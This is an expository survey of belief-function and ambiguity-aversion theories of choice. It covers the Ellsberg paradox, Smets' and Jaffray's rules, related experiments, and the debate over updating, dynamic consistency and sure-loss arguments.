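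The betting frame also resolves an objection that Denœux raises to equal division under complete ignorance. Under three economic scenarios, one stock pays 22, 76 or 25 and another pays 49, 70 or 2. The first stock has the higher average, 41 against 40.3. If we split the first scenario according to whether there is life on Mars, the averages become 36.25 and 42.5, and an investor choosing by average switches to the second stock. Under Smets' rule the split makes no difference, because neither stock's payoff depends on life on Mars.

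Smets' example of a guard at a power plant shows a drawback of this approach. Two unfamiliar alarms go off. According to the manual, one means that circuit C is in one of two states, and the other means that circuit D is in one of three. The guard gives state C₁ a betting probability of 1/2 and state D₁ a betting probability of 1/3. He then reads on the next page that C is in state C₁ exactly when D is in state D₁, so he has given different probabilities to two states that always occur together.

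Smets has the guard keep both numbers, since the beliefs are still 0 and the lists still differ. He considers this an advantage of the model, because a Bayesian guard would have to revise one of the probabilities with no reason to pick either. But a guard who used both numbers as prices could buy a 100-dollar ticket on C₁ for 50 dollars, sell one on D₁ for 33, and lose 17 dollars for certain. To avoid this loss, the guard must use a single list for both bets, so Smets' coherence argument rules out guaranteed losses only on bets that people consider together.

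### Discounting the unknown part

Jiroušek and Shenoy (2017), in *Ambiguity Aversion and a Decision-Theoretic Framework Using Belief Functions*, start from the pignistic probability but reduce it where it rests on ignorance. Their weight for an event A is

$$w(A)=(1-c)\,BetP(A)+c\,Bel(A)$$

where c, from 0 to 1, measures the person's aversion to ambiguity. (They call it α, but it is not Jaffray's pessimism index.) A bet's value is the sum of its payoffs multiplied by these weights, which may add up to less than 1.

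The result depends on whether we weight each colour separately or weight whole events. With c = 0.28, the four bets have these values in dollars:

| Bet | Colour by colour | By whole events |
|---|---|---|
| I, on red | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| II, on black | 24.00 | 24.00 |
| III, on red or yellow | 57.33 | 57.33 |
| IV, on black or yellow | 48.00 | 66.67 |

Both methods favour I over II for any positive c. But the colour-by-colour method discounts black and yellow separately, even though we know their combined chance exactly, so it ranks III above IV. The whole-event method does not discount black-or-yellow, because that event's belief and pignistic probability are both 2/3, so it predicts both Ellsberg choices.

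Jiroušek and Shenoy prefer the whole-event method because it matches what Ellsberg observed, but they leave open how to recognise the better method in general. One possible rule is to group all states with the same payoff, but with more than two payoffs, this can make an act worth less when one of its payoffs rises. An act that pays 99.99 dollars on black or yellow would be worth 66.66 dollars. Raising the payoff on black to 100 dollars would put the two colours in separate groups and reduce the value to 48 dollars, so the person would turn down the extra cent.

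For Ellsberg's four bets, the whole-event method gives the same values as Jaffray's rule with α = (1 + c)/2, so a c of 0.28 corresponds to an α of 0.64. The two rules differ when more colours share the unknown part. Jiroušek and Shenoy describe an urn of n balls in which exactly one is red and the rest may be any of five other colours. A person names a colour and wins 100 dollars if it comes up. The students and researchers they asked informally all named red when the urn held up to seven balls. Most switched at eight or nine, and a few stayed with red at ten or eleven.

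With c = 0.28, Jiroušek and Shenoy's rule switches from red to white at eight balls, where white is worth 12.60 dollars and red 12.50. If we replace the pignistic probability with the plausibility transform, the same c makes the rule switch at three balls, which is far too early. Jaffray's rule can also switch at eight, with an α of about 0.85. But if the other balls could have only two colours instead of five, Jiroušek and Shenoy's rule would switch at four balls, while Jaffray's would still switch at eight, because a bet on white would still put the same mass on {0, 100}. Varying the number of colours would therefore help distinguish equal division from pessimism.

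In *On subjective expected value under ambiguity*, Jiroušek and Kratochvíl (2020) propose a "personal expected value" with a similar coefficient, which can be negative for people who like ambiguity. They briefly compare their models with experimental data.

### Utilities that are intervals

Denœux and Shenoy allow for people who can't put an exact value on an unknown set. Their example is a person who prefers an unknown chance at 100 dollars to a known chance of 20% or less, prefers a known chance of 30% or more to the unknown one, and can't say which is better when the known chance is between 20% and 30%. The unknown set {0, 100} then has a utility of [0.2, 0.3], and the utility of an act is the average of such intervals, weighted by mass. The person prefers one act to another if both ends of its interval are at least as high and the intervals differ. If one interval lies strictly inside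 the other, the acts are incomparable.

For this person, bet II is worth [0.13, 0.20] and bet III [0.47, 0.53], while bets I and IV are worth exactly 1/3 and 2/3. Both Ellsberg choices follow, as they do whenever the upper end of the interval for the unknown set is below 1/2. If that interval contains 1/2 in its interior, as [0.4, 0.6] does, the theory doesn't rank the two bets in either pair. When every interval shrinks to a point, the theory has the same form as Jaffray's. Denœux and Shenoy derive their theory using Dempster's rule for combining independent evidence, because they think Jaffray's justification depends on reading beliefs as lower bounds on probabilities.

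They also object that Smets' rule can favour a dominated act. Suppose the chooser knows nothing about which of four states holds. One act pays 0, 1, 1,000 and 1,000 dollars in those states, and another pays 0, 0, 999 and 1,000. The first act never pays less than the second, but dividing the mass equally among each act's distinct payoffs gives the first an average of about 334 dollars and the second about 666. Smets instead divides the mass among the possibilities that the stakes depend on, which here are all four states. This gives 500.25 dollars for the first act and 499.75 for the second. Expected utility with one probability over the states can never favour a dominated act, so the objection does not apply to Smets' rule with its betting frame.

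### Measuring where people are indifferent

If people divide the unknown part equally, they should be indifferent in both of Ellsberg's choices when red has a chance of 1/3. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, measured this directly. They used decks in which some cards were red and the rest were black or white in unknown proportions, and they varied the share of red cards. They looked for the share r₁ at which a person is indifferent between betting on red and on black, and the share r₂ at which the same person is indifferent between red-or-white and black-or-white. The theories predict different pairs of values:

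| Rule | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division, as in Smets' rule | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Jaffray's rule, α = 3/4 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Lower expected utility (α = 1) | 0 | 0.50 |

Binmore and colleagues used three choices to place each value in one of eight intervals. They counted a pair of values as equal division if each lay in an interval touching 1/3, which would happen one time in sixteen with random answers. About a third of the observations from laboratory subjects met this standard. Equal division predicted better than any rival theory, and lower expected utility predicted very badly.

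In a statistical model of the later sessions, people's underlying indifference points averaged 0.312, close to 1/3, and their random departures from those points leaned slightly towards avoiding ambiguity. A test rejected the model without that lean at the 10% level but not at the 5% level.

Binmore and colleagues had expected more ambiguity aversion and suggest two reasons why they found so little. They had tried to remove suspicion, for instance by counting out the cards for a practice bet in front of the subjects and shuffling them by machine. They also required aversion in both comparisons. If they had used r₁ alone, they would have classified between 53% and 73% of observations as strongly ambiguity-averse, depending on the version of the experiment.

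Another possible explanation was that subjects in the early versions could have bet on black in one choice and on white in a matching one. Because the computer picked at random which bets to play, this would have given them a known overall chance of winning. Removing the matching choices did not increase ambiguity aversion much.

The results are strong evidence against strong pessimism but weaker evidence for Smets' rule. The intervals touching 1/3 run from 2/7 to 3/8, so anyone who follows Jaffray's rule with an α between 0.5 and 0.6 also falls within them. A person with an α of 0.55 would make both Ellsberg choices with the original urn, but in this experiment they would be counted as dividing the unknown part equally.

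## Bayesian objections and the problem of learning

Howard Raiffa published an argument against Ellsberg's choices in 1961. In it, a fair coin decides which bet a person holds. Under plan A, the person bets on red if the coin lands heads and on black-or-yellow if tails. Under plan B, they bet on black if it lands heads and on red-or-yellow if tails.

| Ball | Plan A wins on | Plan B wins on |
|---|---|---|
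| Red | Heads | Tails |
| Black | Tails | Heads |
| Yellow | Tails | Tails |

Each plan has a 1/2 chance of winning, whichever ball is drawn. But someone who makes Ellsberg's choices prefers plan A whether the coin lands heads or tails. A Bayesian concludes that this person should give up at least one of the choices.

Jaffray's rule avoids the contradiction by ranking plan A above plan B. The coin and the two groups of balls together form the source. Plan A wins in cases with a total mass of 1/2 and loses in the others, so its value is 1/2. Plan B is certain to win only on tails and red, which has a mass of 1/6. It may win or lose whenever the ball is one of the sixty, so its value is 1/6 + (1 − α)2/3. Plan A has the higher value whenever α is above 1/2, the same condition that produces Ellsberg's choices.

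Schmeidler's model treats the plans as equal. As Jaffray and Wakker explain, it processes the ambiguity first and the known chances second. For each colour of ball, the coin gives each plan a 1/2 chance of winning, so no ambiguity remains.

Both answers have a drawback. Under Jaffray's rule, a person can reject a plan that offers better odds or prizes whatever ball is drawn. With α = 3/4 and utility proportional to money, plan A is worth 50 dollars. Raising plan B's prize to 140 dollars makes it worth only 46.67, even though it then offers an even chance of 140 dollars for every colour, while plan A offers an even chance of 100.

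Under Schmeidler's model, the person is indifferent before the toss but prefers plan A however the coin lands. This violates the weak sure-thing principle, because heads is an unambiguous event. The model also lets the person remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to choose between black and yellow, which gives them a chance of exactly 1/3 of winning. But once the toss has come out for black, they would rather bet on red.

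### Do people notice the hedge?

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, tested a similar hedge on 27 students. One box held 49 white and 51 red balls, and another held 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. The students could bet on white from the first box, green from the second, or yellow from the second, and a correct bet won 10 dollars. Before the bet took effect, they would see two balls drawn with replacement from the second box, and they had to choose a bet in advance for each of the four possible results.

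Green-then-yellow and yellow-then-green are equally likely whatever the box contains. So a student who bets on green after one and on yellow after the other wins half the time in these cases, while a bet on white wins 49% of the time. The order of the two balls randomizes the bet, as the coin does in Raiffa's argument. But 17 of the 27 students bet on white after both mixed results, and 15 of those 17 said they would also have bet on white without seeing any balls. In all, 18 of the 27 students chose a plan that another plan beats for every mixed composition of the box. With so few students, the 95% confidence interval for this share runs from 46% to 83%.

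Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that the standard models of ambiguity aversion, which rule out such plans, are probably not the right explanation of Ellsberg's original findings either. Their argument does not apply to Jaffray's rule, which allows a person to choose a plan that is worse for every composition. In an appendix, they extend the result to models whose states are the colours of the balls, assuming that moving a prize from white to red always improves a bet, because red is more likely.

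Jaffray's rule also violates that assumption. A bet on white has a known 0.49 chance of winning. A second bet pays on red instead if the next ball from the second box is yellow, and on white otherwise. Under the rule, this second bet is worth 1 − α if the colour of that ball is wholly unknown.

The rule still fits the students' choices poorly. Someone with α above 0.51 who treats every draw from the second box as completely unknown would bet on white in all four cases, but only three students did. Thirteen bet on green after seeing two green balls, on yellow after seeing two yellow balls, and on white otherwise. They apparently treated the balls they saw as evidence about the box, so a theory of their choices needs to account for learning.

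### Learning that the ball is not yellow

If someone looks at the ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn and truthfully reports that it is not yellow, there are two main ways to update the belief function.

*Dempster conditioning* moves each mass to the part of its set compatible with the evidence, then rescales the masses to sum to 1. If we learn that the ball is not yellow, the mass of 1/3 on red stays where it is, and the 2/3 on black-or-yellow moves to black. No mass is lost, so no rescaling is needed.

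*Full Bayesian conditioning* updates every distribution in the credal set by Bayes' rule and takes the new lower bounds. If black has a chance of λ before the news, red's chance afterwards is

$$P(\text{red}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{1/3}{1/3+\lambda}$$

Once we learn that the drawn ball is not yellow, the probability that it is red ranges from 1/3, if the urn contains no yellow balls, to 1, if it contains no black ones, so red has become ambiguous.

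| Conditioning | Red | Black | Choice if α = 1 | Ellsberg choice reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 1/3 | 2/3 | Black | I over II |
| Full Bayesian | 1/3 to 1 | 0 to 2/3 | Red | IV over III |

The two readings of belief lead to different updating methods. If belief is the probability that the evidence proves an event, Dempster conditioning is natural, because evidence that proved "black or yellow" proves "black" once yellow is ruled out. If belief is a lower bound on an unknown chance, it makes sense to update every chance the urn allows. Jaffray was among those who proposed this second method, and Pires (2002) gives axioms for it in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*.

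Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, justify Dempster conditioning in two ways. The first keeps only the distributions that make the news most likely. "Not yellow" is certain if the urn has no yellow balls, so we keep only that composition, which gives red a probability of 1/3 and black 2/3. The second compares bets after the news as if both would have paid the best prize on yellow. The choice between red and black then becomes the choice between bets III and IV, and the chooser prefers IV, so picks black. The two approaches coincide for choosers who can be described both by non-additive probabilities and by sets of distributions.

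The first justification draws a strong conclusion from one ball. The news has a probability of 2/3 even if half of the sixty balls are yellow, so it is weak evidence that none are. Cheng (2019) proposes a compromise in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, which is to shrink the set of distributions part of the way towards the most likely ones before applying Bayes' rule. In the urn with α = 1, shrinking the set by a quarter makes the chooser indifferent between red and black. The chooser prefers red if the set shrinks less than this and black if it shrinks more.

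### Paying twice

A chooser who doesn't foresee the reversal can suffer a sure loss. Suppose someone with α = 1 uses full Bayesian conditioning and owns bet III, on red or yellow. They value it at $33.33 and bet IV at $66.67, so they would pay $10 to exchange III for IV.

If the ball is yellow, both bets win and the chooser has wasted 10 dollars. If they learn that it is not yellow, they know that bet III can win only on red and bet IV only on black. They now value bet III at 33.33 dollars and bet IV at nothing, so they pay another 10 dollars to get bet III back.

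| Ball | Keeps bet III | Exchanges it twice |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 80 |
| Black | 0 | −20 |
| Yellow | 100 | 90 |

A chooser who uses Dempster conditioning is open to the same trick with the other pair of bets. They start with bet II, pay to exchange it for bet I, and then pay again to get bet II back when they learn that the ball is not yellow.

### Why no update rule helps

Changing the update rule cannot remove the problem entirely. *Dynamic consistency* requires a person to carry out, after news arrives, the plan they preferred before it. *Consequentialism* requires them to ignore what would have happened in the cases now ruled out. The strict Ellsberg choices are incompatible with having both:

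1. Before the news, the person prefers I to II. The two bets pay the same on yellow, so by dynamic consistency the person must still prefer I to II on learning that the ball is not yellow.
2. For the same reason, they must still prefer IV to III.
3. After the news, I and III both pay only on red, and II and IV both pay only on black. By consequentialism, the person must therefore prefer I to II exactly when they prefer III to IV, which contradicts the first two steps.

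The proof does not use belief functions, so it also applies to every other theory that permits both choices. Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton had proved more generally in 1993 that beliefs must be Bayesian if dynamic consistency replaces the sure-thing principle among Savage's axioms.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, a draft of the critique they published in 2009, use such results to argue that Ellsberg's choices are mistakes. They call a choice rational if a person does not regret it after seeing it analyzed, and they expect people to be embarrassed by the consequences of these choices. In their view, people have learned to distrust bets whose odds someone else might control, and wrongly apply this habit in the laboratory. Binmore and colleagues tried to remove suspicion and found weak ambiguity aversion, which fits this explanation. But Siniscalchi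 (2009), in *Two out of three ain't bad*, doubts that a misapplied habit could explain the choices of so many subjects across countries and age groups, and notes that some experiments control for it.

### Keeping to the plan

One reply is to give up consequentialism. A person who exchanged bet III for bet IV would keep IV after the news, because they chose it as part of a plan that also covered yellow. Jaffray worked on this approach to sequential decisions in the late 1990s. He treated a person's successive selves as cooperating on a plan so that they avoid dominated plans.

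In *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2009) construct update rules that preserve the original plan. In the urn, a chooser with α = 1 who holds bet IV can discard every composition with fewer than 15 black balls and apply Bayes' rule to the rest. Red and black then both have a lower bound of 1/3, so the chooser has no reason to abandon black.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that such a chooser takes sunk costs into account. In their example, the prize is 100 dollars, and the chooser can pay a 30-dollar fee to make yellow a winning colour. The chooser then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, chooses between red and black. Paying and planning to bet on black is worth 66.67 − 30 = 36.67 dollars, while not paying and planning to bet on red is worth 33.33. So the chooser pays and later bets on black. If the fee were 40 dollars, the chooser would not pay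 and would later bet on red. The news and the difference between the bets at the second choice are the same in both cases.

Siniscalchi replies that the fee only determines which plan the person adopts, and that the approach is meant to let the past matter. But he shares some of the critics' doubts and gives an example without a fee. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red, at most 30 are black and the rest are yellow. The person plans a bet on red or black, then learns that the ball drawn is not yellow. If yellow would have won, they plan to bet on black, and can keep to that plan only by discarding every composition except 30 of each colour, which leaves no ambiguity. If yellow would have lost, they plan to bet on red and can keep all the compositions. Whether ambiguity remains after the same news therefore depends on a prize that is no longer available. This is hard to reconcile with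 Ellsberg's idea that ambiguity depends on the quality of a person's information.

### Foreseeing the change of mind

Siniscalchi prefers to keep consequentialism and give up dynamic consistency. A person who can predict their later choices picks the best plan among those they will follow. The owner of bet III would foresee exchanging bet IV back for bet III, and would therefore refuse to pay for the first exchange. They lose no money, but they miss out on bet IV, which they value more.

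Such a person may avoid free information. They will commit to black-or-yellow now rather than choose after learning whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this absurd, since a statistician should not want to ignore data. Siniscalchi answers that the person wants to avoid a later choice that looks bad now, not the information itself. If they could bind themselves to a plan, information could never hurt, because the plan could ignore it.

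In one of his examples, the two effects cancel out. Without news, the person can bet either on red-or-yellow or on black alone. With news, they can claim the prize if the ball is yellow and choose between red and black if it isn't. If they could commit in advance, they would plan to choose black, which amounts to bet IV and raises the value from 33.33 to 66.67 dollars. If they can't, they will choose red after the news and end up with bet III, which was available without it.

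Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may throw away cigarettes to resist a craving, but they think a person can simply change a way of reasoning that leads to regret. Siniscalchi replies that we should study people's preferences only after they have had time to reconsider them. If their preferences are still dynamically inconsistent, he argues, calling them irrational expresses the critic's own taste. He is right that these preferences involve no logical contradiction. But both sides ask whether people would stand by their choices on reflection, and neither side's arguments establish how many would.

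### Restricting the news

In *Recursive multiple-priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) keep both requirements for a fixed sequence of news by restricting the set of distributions. Their condition, *rectangularity*, requires the set to contain every combination of a possible probability of the news and a possible distribution after it, even if the two come from different compositions of the urn.

Ellsberg's credal set meets this condition if the news is whether the ball is red, but not if it is whether the ball is yellow. One composition of the urn gives "not yellow" a chance of 1/3, and another gives red a chance of 1/3 given "not yellow". Combining them would give red a chance of 1/9, which contradicts the urn's description.

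We could add all the missing combinations to the set, but this would change the choices. Red's chance would then range from 1/9 to 1, so black-or-yellow would have a lower bound of 0, while red-or-yellow would keep its lower bound of 1/3. A chooser with α = 1 would pick bets I and III, as a Bayesian might, and would no longer make the second Ellsberg choice. Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency may be limiting in some settings. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should also cover information that causes problems for the theory, and learning that a ball is not yellow is not unusual.

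A more recent proposal, *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, aims for as much dynamic consistency as possible when people revise their beliefs. But it assumes that people rank acts by a single benchmark distribution before they receive new information, which rules out Ellsberg's choices at that stage.

### Smets' model and sure loss

A chooser who follows Smets is indifferent between the two bets in each of Ellsberg's pairs, so the proof above does not apply. But Smets combined Dempster conditioning with betting probabilities, which raises a related problem. Each colour starts with a betting probability of 1/3. If the chooser learns that the ball is not yellow, Bayes' rule would raise black's betting probability to 1/2, but Dempster conditioning raises it to 2/3.

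In a 1993 paper, Smets argued that his transferable belief model is not vulnerable to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses whatever happens, even though the model does not update by Bayes' rule. Paul Snow disagreed in *The Vulnerability of the Transferable Belief Model to Dutch Books* (1998).

A calculation with the urn shows what is at stake. Suppose a person treats betting probabilities as fair prices and makes these trades:

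- Before the news, they sell a ticket for 50 dollars that pays 100 on black and refunds the 50 on yellow.
- They also pay 12 dollars for a ticket that pays 18 if the ball is not yellow.
- If they learn that the ball is not yellow, they pay 66 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 on black.

If the ball is yellow, they lose 12 dollars. Otherwise, the two tickets on black cancel out, and they lose 66 − 50 − 6 = 10 dollars.

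The person could avoid this loss by pricing the refundable ticket at 66 dollars from the start, in line with their later beliefs. But they could then buy it for 66 and sell separate tickets with the same payoffs, 100 on black and 66 on yellow, for about 55 in total. So the model avoids such losses only if we restrict which bets the person can combine, as with Smets' power-plant guard.

### Which requirement people give up

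Experiments suggest that people are more willing to change their plans than to let ruled-out cases affect their choices. In 2000, Michèle Cohen, Gilboa, Jaffray and Schmeidler ran a version of the three-colour urn experiment in which participants received new information. *An Experimental Test of the Predictive Power of Dynamic Ambiguity Models* (Georgalos, 2019) reports that Cohen and her colleagues assumed consequentialism and found that full Bayesian conditioning explained behaviour better than keeping only the most likely distributions. This counts against Dempster conditioning, which in the urn is equivalent to keeping only those distributions.

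Adam Dominiak, Peter Duersch and Jean-Philippe Lefort dropped that assumption in a similar experiment in 2012 to test both requirements. Their subjects often violated dynamic consistency but violated consequentialism less often. Full Bayesian conditioning again did better. Han Bleichrodt and co-authors likewise found in 2021 that most ambiguity-averse subjects satisfied consequentialism but not dynamic consistency, while most ambiguity-neutral subjects satisfied both.

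Georgalos used a different design, with 58 subjects and a transparent machine that kept 20 balls in constant motion. Subjects could see that the balls were pink, blue and yellow but could not easily count them. In each of 60 questions, they divided tokens among the colours, learned that one colour had not come up, and divided the remaining tokens again. The cash value of each token depended on the winning colour. At least 70% of the choices were dynamically inconsistent. Since subjects had to set exact numbers of tokens with sliders, some of these inconsistencies may have been slips rather than changes of preference.

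The results on update rules were less clear. Georgalos fitted each model to some of a subject's answers and used it to predict the rest. Under general Choquet expected utility, the counterpart of full Bayesian conditioning predicted best. Under a simpler version, which mixes an ordinary probability with extra weight on the best and worst outcomes, Dempster conditioning did better. A version of *prospect theory*, which evaluates gains and losses separately and distorts the weights on events, predicted best overall, with Choquet expected utility close behind. Models based on sets of distributions predicted well for only a small group of subjects.
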